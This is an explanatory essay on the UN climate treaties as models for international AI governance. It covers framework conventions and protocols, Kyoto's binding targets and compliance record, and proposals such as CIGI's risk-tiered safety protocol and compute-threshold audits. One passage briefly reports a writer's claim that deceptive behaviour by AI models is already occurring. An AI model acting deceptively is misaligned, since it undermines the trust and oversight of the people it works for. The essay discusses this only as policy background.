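# The UN climate treaties as a model for AI treaties

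## The climate treaties and why AI writers turned to them

The UN climate treaties are three linked agreements on limiting global warming: the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Several writers on AI governance now propose modelling an AI treaty on some part of them. They usually worry most that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could cause harm too large for any single government to contain.

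The Council of Europe already has a binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in 2024, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Writers who look to the climate regime generally want something broader that includes most of the world's states, but they differ widely on which part of that regime to copy.

### Three treaties, one process

| Treaty | Adopted | In force | What it asks of states |
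|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC | 9 May 1992 | 21 March 1994 | All states report their emissions and plan measures; industrialised states aim to return to 1990 emission levels by 2000 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 11 December 1997 | 16 February 2005 | Industrialised states keep within fixed national emission limits, at first for 2008–2012 |
| Paris Agreement | 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | Every state sets its own climate plan and renews it every five years |

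Signing a treaty does not yet bind a state. The state must also ratify it, which means formally agreeing to be bound, and the treaty enters into force only when enough states have done so. The UNFCCC needed fifty ratifications. According to Digital Watch's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 154 countries signed it, and by December 2006 the number of ratifications had reached 189, as the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) records. (The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.)

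The Kyoto Protocol had stricter conditions for entering into force. It needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised states that together produced at least 55% of all industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Meeting these conditions took almost seven years. The Paris Agreement set a similar double threshold, but based on global emissions, and met it in less than ten months.

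The UNFCCC is a framework convention, a treaty that sets goals, general duties and a standing process, and leaves detailed rules to later agreements. A protocol is one of those later agreements and a treaty in its own right, so a state can join the convention without joining the protocol, but not the reverse. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which it had signed. The Paris Agreement is also a separate treaty under the convention, although its negotiators avoided the word "protocol".

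The Conference of the Parties, or COP, is the annual meeting of the member states and links the three treaties. It reviews implementation, takes decisions and can adopt new protocols. Governments have never agreed on voting rules for the COP, so in practice it decides by consensus, and a few determined objectors can delay or weaken a text. The most recent meeting, COP31, was held in Antalya in November 2026.

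### What the 1992 convention contains

The preamble to the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* calls climate change "a common concern of humankind". It notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and that emissions per head in developing countries were still fairly low. Much of the agreement that follows is based on those two observations.

The objective of the UNFCCC, set out in Article 2, is to stabilize greenhouse gas concentrations in the air at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate ("anthropogenic" means caused by humans). Governments should reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to stay secure, and economic development to continue sustainably. The article doesn't specify the level. Governments agreed in 1992 that some level of interference would be dangerous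 but put off deciding which. They first wrote a temperature limit into a treaty 23 years later, in Paris, where they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to make efforts to stay within 1.5°C.

The convention gives different duties to different groups of states. Every party must compile an inventory of its emissions, draw up a national programme of measures, cooperate on research and technology, and report to the COP. The industrialised states, listed in Annex I, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The text sets no binding national limit and no penalty for missing that aim. A smaller group of the richest states must also pay for much of what the convention requires of developing countries, including the full agreed cost of their reports.

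This division rests on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states share the problem, but they differ in how much they have contributed to it and in their capacity to address it, so developed countries should take the lead. The convention also recognizes economic development and ending poverty as developing countries' overriding priorities. Under another of its principles, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against it.

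### The argument from similarity

Writers on AI use the climate treaties as a model because they think AI has the features that made those treaties necessary. Their argument depends on several claims, some stronger than others.

One reason AI writers turned to the climate treaties is that both problems involve harm that crosses borders. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted anywhere warms every country. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argue that AI is similar because data, models and deployed systems move between countries, and a gap in one state's rules can grow into a risk for all of them. They call this the "barrel effect", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. The claim fits a dangerous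 model that anyone can download, but it fits a biased hiring program much less well, because the harm falls mostly where an employer uses the program, and a national regulator can deal with it there.

Restraint is also a burden on the state that exercises it, so states can free ride by benefiting from other states' restraint without exercising any themselves. Suppose there are ten equal states, and each can cut its emissions. A state that cuts loses 5, and its cut brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten cut, each gains 10, loses 5 and ends up 5 ahead. But a state that does nothing while the other nine cut ends up 9 ahead. Whatever the others do, a state loses 5 and gains only 1 from its own cut, so without an agreement no state cuts and they all end up with zero.

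Slowing down a training run or holding back a release seems to create the same free-rider problem as cutting emissions, and may create a worse one. Emissions are a by-product of things people want, whereas AI capability is what rivals compete for. A state that carries on while others pause avoids the burden of pausing and also gains a lead. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) compares the stakes, as governments see them, with those of nuclear weapons, and warns of secrecy, mistrust and pre-emption. These concerns are familiar from arms control and suggest that free riding is only part of the problem.

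Governments signed the UNFCCC while researchers still disagreed about how much warming to expect and where, and AI writers take this as proof that states can act before the evidence is complete. The science of AI is also unsettled. Zeng and colleagues point to abilities that appear suddenly once a model passes a certain size, and to the lack of mature indicators for monitoring risk. In 1992, though, climate negotiators had a quantity to write into Article 2. Scientists had been measuring the concentration of carbon dioxide directly since the 1950s, and they agreed on how to do it. AI has no equivalent measure yet. The computing power used to train a model can be counted, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and Pearls and Irritations notes that the output of AI is hard to verify and that capabilities spread easily once they exist as software.

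The last claim is that costs and benefits fall unevenly, and here AI closely resembles climate change. Zeng and colleagues report from UN figures that seven of the 193 UN member states had taken part in all of the seven main international initiatives on AI governance, and 118 had taken part in none. Countries of the Global North have about 75% of the most powerful supercomputers, while Africa has less than 1%. Relative to income per head, AI chips can cost African countries 10 to 30 times what they cost a rich country. The leading states worry about security and competitive advantage, while the rest worry about getting access at all, much as developing countries in 1992 wanted room to industrialise.

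The climate treaties ask more of rich countries partly because those countries had already emitted most of the greenhouse gas, but AI has no comparable stock of past damage to assign responsibility for. Zeng and colleagues propose differentiated responsibilities for AI based on each country's level of development, technology and existing capacity to govern. Their version of the principle therefore depends mostly on a country's ability to act, with little role for blame.

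Even if all these claims were true, they would not favor the climate treaties over other treaties as a model. Ozone depletion, epidemics and nuclear proliferation also involve harm across borders and a temptation to free ride, and states have responded to them with quite different treaties. The similarities make a fair case that AI needs some international agreement, but which form it should take depends on the details and on how well each form has worked.

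### Schwab on what is alike and what is not

Josephine Schwab, a team lead at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce, a research group, has written the most direct comparison of the climate and AI fields, in an essay for readers in both. She finds it odd that people in the two fields talk to each other so little. She says both face free riding and political inertia, but she puts more weight on the dynamics they share: early decisions that lock in later ones, feedback loops, and irreversible tipping points. She disputes a study that rated AI as a "sectoral" risk with low to medium economic stakes, replying that AI-driven cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour by models are already happening.

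For her, the main difference between climate change and AI is speed. Climate change unfolds over generations, and politicians largely wasted the decades they had to act. AI may compress a similar span of risk into a few rounds of training, which may leave only years for precaution. People also misjudged climate change because it long seemed too slow and abstract to be urgent, whereas they misjudge AI because it moves too fast for policymakers to form new instincts about it.

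This difference somewhat weakens the case for borrowing. Almost thirteen years passed between the adoption of the UNFCCC and the day its first binding limits took legal effect. Zeng and colleagues similarly contrast negotiations that take years with AI systems that change by the month or even the week. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a long-time climate campaigner, draws the more practical lesson that people in AI safety should learn from other people's mistakes, because they will have less time to learn from their own.

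Schwab's examples of how to do better come from outside the three treaties. Her model of quick action is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which governments negotiated within about two years to deal with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Her closest parallel to frontier AI is solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, where a few actors could impose a change on everyone before any rules exist. She wants AI to have licensing before deployment, forecasts of capabilities and international coordination, but only international coordination has a clear precedent in the climate regime. One reader who works on climate told her that the essay offered few lessons anyone could act on, and Schwab agreed that it was "more diagnostic". That seems fair, since she makes a good case for early precaution but leaves the design of a treaty to others.

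### Who borrows what

A large part of the literature draws on the IPCC rather than on any climate treaty. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, four years before the convention, to assess published research, and its findings bind no one. The report by Zeng and colleagues is a clear example. Its lessons from climate governance come from the IPCC, and the UNFCCC, Kyoto and Paris appear only in footnotes and tables. One table lists all three beside the IPCC as "core mechanisms", which blurs the line between a body that reports on the science and treaties that place duties on states. The report does take the principle of differentiated responsibilities from the convention, together with the idea of equal participation. It also suggests that a future UN platform could gradually build up obligations for states through international conventions, and a footnote gives the UNFCCC as an example. But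 it treats nuclear safety, trade, health, aviation and shipping as equally important sources, and it warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

The UN has created something like an IPCC for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel delivered its first report on 1 July 2026, in time for a two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The IPCC itself is under some strain. At COP31, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, warned governments against undermining its scientists (The Irish Times, *Mary Robinson warns countries at Cop31 against undermining IPCC scientists*, 2026).

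Two months earlier, Robinson had written about AI herself, with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) introduces its case with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as the risks that the world has governed before, rather than climate change, even though Robinson is closely associated with climate diplomacy.

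Other writers mention the climate treaties without taking a design from them. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) cites the IPCC and the Paris Agreement to show that the response to climate change, though inadequate, is enormous compared with the response to AI. Meer's *I asked ChatGPT whether humanity should regulate AI* lists Paris alongside the Geneva Conventions and several other treaties, and remarks that countries have "proved much better at forging pacts than at keeping them". *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* draws its lessons from the climate movement rather than the treaties, and recommends building organisations and patient relationships with people in power.

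Writers who do want to borrow from the climate treaties favor different parts of them. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes the 1992 model, a general convention with protocols to follow, in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Pearls and Irritations prefers the 2015 model, with voluntary national commitments inside a framework that states keep revising. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, looks to the yearly COP meetings for lessons for the series of international AI summits. None of these writers advocates binding national limits like those in the Kyoto Protocol. The nearest AI equivalent would be a limit on something countable, most likely the computing power that a state allows for training a single system.

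## A general convention first, detailed protocols later

Two proposals from 2024 would structure an AI treaty like the 1992 UNFCCC, with a framework convention first and protocols later. One is from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), and the other is from the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Both borrow this structure but very little of the UNFCCC's content.

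### How the two steps work

A framework convention normally starts with an objective, which also governs any later protocols. It then sets out broad duties, often no more exact than taking "measures" or "steps" towards the objective. It also creates the bodies that continue the process, usually a conference of the parties (COP) and an administrative secretariat.

A convention's duties bind every member once it enters into force, whatever the other members do, but a vague duty is hard to break. If a convention required states to take suitable measures against dangerous AI, a government could argue that a reporting form was enough. A protocol might forbid any training run above a compute threshold without an outside safety test, so that an inspector could tell whether a state had complied.

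Most protocols are open only to members of the parent convention, so a state that wants a say in the detailed rules has to join the convention first. Joining is easy because the convention's duties are loose. Villalobos and Maas, drawing on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, add that governments can no longer choose their negotiating partners issue by issue, so weaker states know they will be included when the protocols are negotiated. Being included does not guarantee a result, and the latest climate COP ended without an agreement, according to Euronews' *COP31 talks end with no deal* (2026).

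The more traditional approach, which Villalobos and Maas call piecemeal, is to write a separate treaty for each problem, with detailed rules from the start and no process for adding later agreements. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want this kind of treaty, modelled on the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), which uses armed conflict as its main example, argues more generally that a narrow problem gives governments less to bargain over, so they are more likely to agree on something useful soon. Villalobos and Maas concede that single-issue treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to have firmer enforcement. For instance, the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty itself obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards.

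Some treaties mix the two approaches. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has detailed rules on transport, which states could agree on at the time, and leaves it to a later protocol to settle who pays for damage.

### CIGI's convention and its safety protocol

In the CIGI proposal, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare, Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara outline a convention with one overall objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, and three sub-objectives, each with its own possible protocols.

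| Sub-objective | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Realise and share the benefits of AI | Access to AI tools and skills; use of AI for global public goods; sharing of productivity gains |
| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; AI "super-persuasion" and freedom of thought; military use |
| Decide inclusively on global AI issues | Legitimate decisions about future AI; worldwide reflection on human-level and sentient AI |

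The nine topics are examples, and the authors accept that existing treaties may already cover some of them. They would create only a COP at first and leave most other institutions to the protocols, so that the convention can be signed quickly.

They want an early protocol on public safety because the harm could be catastrophic and could come within a few years, and all governments want to avoid it. The protocol would bar states from allowing anyone within their control to develop or use a system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. States would also have to enforce common standards and cooperate with inspections of AI facilities.

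How strict the rules were would depend on the risk of the system:

- **Negligible risk:** no common rules, though governments could still regulate at home.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence. National authorities could issue it, but under global standards that might include outside safety tests and protection of the trained model against theft.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system, so that companies and countries do not cut corners in a race.
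- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may develop the system, the joint laboratory included, until adequate safety measures exist.

Five institutions would run the scheme. A political council would set the thresholds between the tiers, a scientific commission would estimate the risk of different types of system, and an agency would write the licensing standards and monitor states. The other two would be the joint laboratory and an adjudicator for disputes.

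Deciding which tier a system belongs in is the difficult part. CIGI cites a numerical limit from nuclear power, where regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe core damage to be below 1 in 10,000. No one can calculate such a figure for an AI system with any confidence. CIGI proposes that when scientists disagree, regulators should use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better measurement, since a more precise estimate could move their system into a less restrictive tier.

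CIGI cites the UNFCCC and the UN convention on organised crime as examples of framework conventions. It lists climate change as one of several partial models, along with nuclear energy and non-proliferation, aviation and financial institutions. The safety protocol looks much more like nuclear governance than anything in the climate regime, since none of the three climate treaties licenses an industry or bans a technology.

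CIGI's plan has a weakness. A framework convention is easy to join because it requires little, but CIGI wants to follow it almost at once with a protocol that would require more of the leading AI states than Kyoto required of any country. It suggests that a core group could adopt the protocol first and others could join later. Until the others joined, they could keep building systems that the group had banned.

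### The hybrid of Villalobos and Maas

Villalobos and Maas think that an ordinary framework convention on AI would probably fail, as many others have. They propose a hybrid with a wide scope, vague duties where states disagree, and detailed duties where they already agree. The detailed duties could include "red lines", such as a ban on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may pursue goals their makers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse on a large scale. An existing or new international body would check compliance from the start. If governments would not accept full verification, the convention should at least include a basic version that the COP could develop without waiting for a protocol.

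The evidence that states already agree is weaker than the proposal needs. It consists of UN General Assembly resolutions from 2024 in which member states called for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Those resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for trustworthy AI without accepting a ban on systems its own companies want to build. The line on long-range planning has also become harder to draw since 2024, because companies now sell AI agents that work on a task for hours.

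The hybrid also has two ways to discourage delay and free riding. The first is a list of protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, with room for unforeseen topics. The list would give the COP an agenda, but it would require members only to negotiate, not to agree. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members to pursue nuclear disarmament talks in good faith, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

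The second device is economic. States could make access to their markets depend on compliance with international standards for risk management, or reserve some of the benefits of AI for members, much as the nuclear regime offers peaceful technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Even non-members might then follow the rules to keep their customers. Villalobos and Maas compare this to the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies adopt EU rules in order to sell there. Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, cautions in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that the EU's data protection law had a powerful Brussels effect, but the AI Act has yet to show one.

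Villalobos and Maas treat the climate regime mostly as a warning. They cite its COP as an example of a useful body, but they also cite research that attributes slow emission cuts partly to the UNFCCC's lack of concrete duties.

### What speaks for and against the method

The political argument for a framework convention is that it could keep rival blocs in one treaty. Without one, Villalobos and Maas write, the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety, with limits mild enough to preserve their lead. China might then gather countries that feel excluded into a second treaty, with strong duties to share benefits and strict rules on risk. The two sets of rules would conflict, and neither would cover every country. A framework convention could start with loose duties on both safety and benefit sharing, so that each side would find its main concern in the text, and leave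 the disputes to later protocols.

Uncertainty is another reason to leave the details for later. While a technology is new, regulators know too little about it to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. States rarely manage to amend a large treaty, so a detailed one written in a hurry could lock in a bad rule for decades. A framework convention leaves the detailed rules open, and ambitious governments can meanwhile do more than it requires.

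General conventions can also do less than the situation requires. Villalobos and Maas fear that many governments would do only the minimum the convention demanded. States could also join the convention for the credit and then refuse to join the protocols, as the United States did with Kyoto. If different states joined different protocols, the rules would still be fragmented. Worst of all, people could mistake a weak convention for comprehensive regulation and put less effort into something better.

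The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück argues that settling for a framework convention is already a sign of stalemate, because states that could agree on firm rules would write them down at once. The same disagreements then come back when the protocols are due. But this also means that the slow record of framework conventions is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, since governments choose it for the problems on which they are furthest apart. A detailed climate treaty in 1992 might have attracted few members or never existed.

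### Climate speed and ozone speed

Villalobos and Maas count from when each convention entered into force. Kyoto took effect 11 years after the UNFCCC, and Paris 22 years after it. The gaps were similar for the 1992 UN biodiversity convention, whose protocols took effect after 10 and 21 years. The exception is the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework convention on the ozone layer, whose Montreal Protocol entered into force only about four months after the convention did.

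The four months are misleading because states had already negotiated the Montreal Protocol by the time the Vienna Convention entered into force. They adopted the convention in March 1985, but it took three and a half years to enter into force, longer than the UNFCCC took. A fairer comparison counts from the day states adopt the convention. Suppose they adopt one on AI on 1 January 2027, which is optimistic, since nobody has begun to negotiate it.

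| Step | Climate | AI at climate speed | Ozone | AI at ozone speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention adopted | May 1992 | January 2027 | March 1985 | January 2027 |
| First protocol adopted | December 1997 | August 2032 | September 1987 | June 2029 |
| Convention in force | March 1994 | November 2028 | September 1988 | July 2030 |
| First protocol in force | February 2005 | October 2039 | January 1989 | October 2030 |
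| Paris Agreement in force | November 2016 | June 2051 | – | – |

AI capabilities are growing on a much shorter timescale. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

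At that rate, task length would double six times before the convention entered into force in November 2028, at the pace of the climate convention. Tasks would have grown from 27 hours to about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. By October 2030, when the first protocol would take effect at the pace of the ozone treaties, they would have grown to around 80 years of work. Few people would trust the trend that far, and the length of a software task is not a measure of danger. But even if doubling took three times as long, task length would double four times, a sixteenfold increase, before any detailed rule applied on the ozone timetable.

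So the objection about speed applies to the best precedent as well as the worst. It also applies to separate single-issue treaties, since they need ratification too, but their detailed rules are at least in place once they enter into force.

The ozone case suggests two ways to save time. Its negotiators started on the protocol before the convention entered into force, and CIGI wants the same overlap for AI. Members of the Montreal Protocol can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without a new round of ratification. CIGI's proposed council could adjust the risk thresholds similarly. The protocol also restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, much like the economic pressure Villalobos and Maas have in mind.

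Other advantages of the ozone negotiators are harder to reproduce. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after states adopted the Vienna Convention. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they expected substitutes to become available. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer substitute to sell, and no single discovery has settled the argument about the risk for governments. Kyoto's delay, on the other hand, came partly from its own strict conditions for entering into force. An AI protocol could set looser conditions, but it would then start without some of the states that matter most.

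### Where things stand

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which states negotiated in about two years, is already called a framework convention, but it would do little about frontier AI. Each member can decide how to apply it to private companies, and it exempts national security. Villalobos and Maas add that it makes exceptions for national defence and for activities before deployment. Most of the work that worries writers on frontier risk happens inside private companies, and much of it happens before release.

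GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), by Wade Hoxtell, accepts that such exemptions will probably weaken the treaty, but finds that the compromises also made it more adaptable and easier for countries outside Europe to join. Villalobos and Maas are more doubtful. A country that took no part in the negotiations may not want to join, and needs the members' unanimous consent if it does. India has stayed out of the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, and Brazil did so until 2022, partly because neither helped write it. China was likewise absent from the AI negotiations.

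The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The treaty needs only five ratifications to enter into force, but three must come from Council members, and the EU is not a member. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows no date on which the treaty starts to bind the EU. By June 2026 the treaty had been open for signature for 21 months. The UNFCCC collected fifty ratifications and entered into force in about the same time.

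The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion and cannot adopt binding rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposes a step-by-step roadmap for the Dialogue that would help carry out the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, two 2024 UN agreements that are not treaties. Expectations in Geneva this summer were low, and one speaker quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* called agreement among the 193 member states "almost impossible".

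China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and governments signed the founding agreement there a year later. Huang argues that such an organisation should grow through a framework convention and protocols, so that duties can increase as members come to agree. Shared computing power and the testing of frontier models would each have a protocol with its own voting rules. Huang models the binding duties on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and does not draw on the climate treaties. Huang would also limit the organisation to civilian AI and leave military uses to other treaties.

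The United States signed the Council of Europe treaty in September 2024, under President Biden. A year later Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) see the UN forum advancing while the two leading AI powers move further apart. A framework convention is supposed to bridge this split, but it can only do so if both countries join. The UNFCCC at least had the United States as a member from the start.

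## Binding targets: the Kyoto Protocol and its lessons for AI

The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, and most of the lessons that writers on AI draw from the treaty concern that absence. Kyoto is the only one of the three UN climate treaties that set a binding emissions limit for each rich state and a penalty for exceeding it.

### Budgets, trading and the penalty

The protocol set targets for 38 industrialised states, including the former communist countries of Europe, and turned each target into an emission budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012. The EU states, for example, promised to emit 8% less than in 1990, so their budget was 92% of their 1990 emissions, multiplied by five. Budgets were measured in units of one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Together, the targets were meant to cut emissions by at least 5%.

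A state could keep to its budget without making all the cuts at home. It could buy spare units from another state that had a budget, or pay for a project that reduced emissions there. Under the Clean Development Mechanism it could also buy credits from projects in developing countries, which had no budgets. Wiener and Felgenhauer (2024), in *The Evolving International Climate Change Regime*, note a weakness of credits from sellers without an emissions budget, who may exaggerate how much they would have emitted without the project.

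The rule for entry into force gave some states unusual leverage. The United States accounted for about 36% of the industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Once it stayed out, the treaty could not reach the required 55% without Russia, which accounted for about 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

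After the period ended and experts had reviewed the figures, states had about 100 days to buy any units they still lacked. Under the United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), a state that remained over budget lost 1.3 tonnes from its next budget for every tonne of excess, could no longer sell units, and had to submit a plan for meeting its next target.

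Suppose a state has a budget of 100 and emits 110. It is 10 over, so it loses 13 (10 × 1.3) from its next budget. The table shows what happens if the state keeps emitting 110 in each period and the rate stays at 1.3, although governments would have had to set the rate for later periods by amending the protocol.

| Period | Original budget | Deduction | Budget left | Emissions | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
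| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 13 | 87 | 110 | 23 |
| 3 | 100 | 29.9 | 70.1 | 110 | 39.9 |

According to the IPCC, the economist Scott Barrett objected that a state could postpone its emissions cuts indefinitely, though the total it owed would keep growing.

States also had quicker ways to avoid the deduction. Since they negotiated their own targets, a state due to lose 13 units from its next budget could hold out for a budget of 113 instead of 100. It could also refuse a target for the next period, which would leave nothing to deduct from, or leave the treaty on a year's notice. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect two weeks before the first period ended. Japan stayed in the protocol but took no target for the second period, 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created the second period entered into force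 on the last day of that period.

### What the targets achieved

All the states that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) used the final emissions data, which became available only at the end of 2015. They count 36 countries that participated fully. Nine of these emitted more than their budgets allowed and made up the difference with units and credits. As a group, the members emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target.

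Most of that surplus owed little to climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of it to "hot air", the spare units of former communist countries whose industries had shrunk after 1990, before anyone negotiated a target. The rules for counting forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion, and together the two exceed the whole surplus. The group would still have met its target if only one of them had been removed. It would also have met it if the United States and Canada had taken part, though the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller.

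A state with a loose budget can comply by doing nothing, so compliance alone doesn't prove that the protocol reduced emissions. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used countries without targets to estimate what the ratifying countries would have emitted without the protocol, and found that they emitted about 7% less than that. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, used a related method on one country at a time and found no significant effect for any major emitter with a binding target. The two results are compatible if the effect was modest, because a small reduction can be hard to detect in a single country's noisy data but detectable across a group.

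Kyoto's binding targets cut emissions at home, but some of the reduction was offset by leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places without the restriction. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) found that the targets cut domestic emissions by about 7%. But the countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall, and the paper concluded that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on world emissions. States that accept targets may differ from others in ways that affect emissions anyway, so the study used membership of the International Criminal Court to isolate the effect of the commitment. Aichele and Felbermayr's later study, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), found that the targets raised the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by around 8%.

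### Perlo's reading, and why the United States stayed out

Perlo, writing a week after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, draws both encouragement and a warning from Kyoto. He is encouraged that governments at the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995, agreed to negotiate stronger commitments, even though by his account the scientific consensus on human responsibility became very strong only in about 2001. He wants leaders at the AI summits to show the same willingness by at least opening serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements. He suggests they could draft the text now, so that it is ready if severe risks become concrete.

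Perlo's warning is about ratification. He thinks the negotiators were too optimistic about what politicians at home would accept, and that the American refusal to ratify essentially wrecked the treaty. Kyoto placed no limit on China's emissions because China counted as a developing country, and American politicians saw that they would be capping their own economy while China was free to burn coal. The grievance persisted, and in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act".

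Perlo also writes that many countries fell short of their targets by 2012. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of Shishlov and colleagues that nine countries exceeded their emissions budgets before trading and none did afterwards, Canada having already left the protocol. Perlo's claim that Kyoto failed to stem global emissions is better supported. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were 53% higher in 2012 than in 1990, according to IEDM, a free-market think tank in Montreal.

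The order of events makes his advice harder to follow than it looks. The US Senate stated its conditions on 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, so the negotiators had a clear warning. Its resolution passed by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush then rejected it.

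The exemption came from the Berlin meeting. The resolution's preamble, printed in the Congressional Record on govinfo, objects that the meeting had ruled out any new commitments for developing countries, a group that included China, India and Brazil. The early start that Perlo admires therefore also produced the exemption he blames. The exemption soon became outdated. When governments met in Kyoto, the United States emitted almost twice as much carbon dioxide as China, but Wiener and Felgenhauer report that China overtook it in about 2006. An AI treaty that sorted states by their present capabilities could become outdated even faster.

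The US Senate's resolution opposed new limits for industrialised states unless developing countries also accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. On this point the senators were asking for more binding targets, so the resolution does not show that binding targets in general drive states away. It also required that the agreement not seriously harm the US economy, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*. A senator who disliked any limit could vote for the resolution on that ground, so the 95 votes do not prove that the Senate would have ratified a treaty that bound China.

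Canada's exit is better evidence against binding targets, because Canada had ratified the treaty and withdrew when it faced the cost of complying. But the treaty's limited coverage also mattered, since Canada's largest trading partner, the United States, was outside it. Japan's refusal to take on a second target suggests that the problem was limited coverage rather than binding targets, because its government wanted a single agreement that covered all the major emitters.

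Exempting China seems to have done the Kyoto Protocol more damage than making the targets binding. The lesson for AI would be to put the United States and China under the same limits from the start. But equal limits are hard to define, because China has less computing power than the United States and could reasonably ask for room to catch up. That would reopen the 1997 argument over exempting developing countries.

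### What an AI target would count

Kyoto's limits were measured in tonnes of emissions, while most proposals for limits on AI would use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". A network of public AI safety institutes would audit any model above a compute threshold, civilian or military, during its development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike CIGI's safety protocol, this treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory.

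A Kyoto target capped a state's total emissions, whereas the conditional treaty's threshold would let a state train any number of large models as long as each one passed its audits. The treaty would bind states to inspect the models and, if necessary, to stop training.

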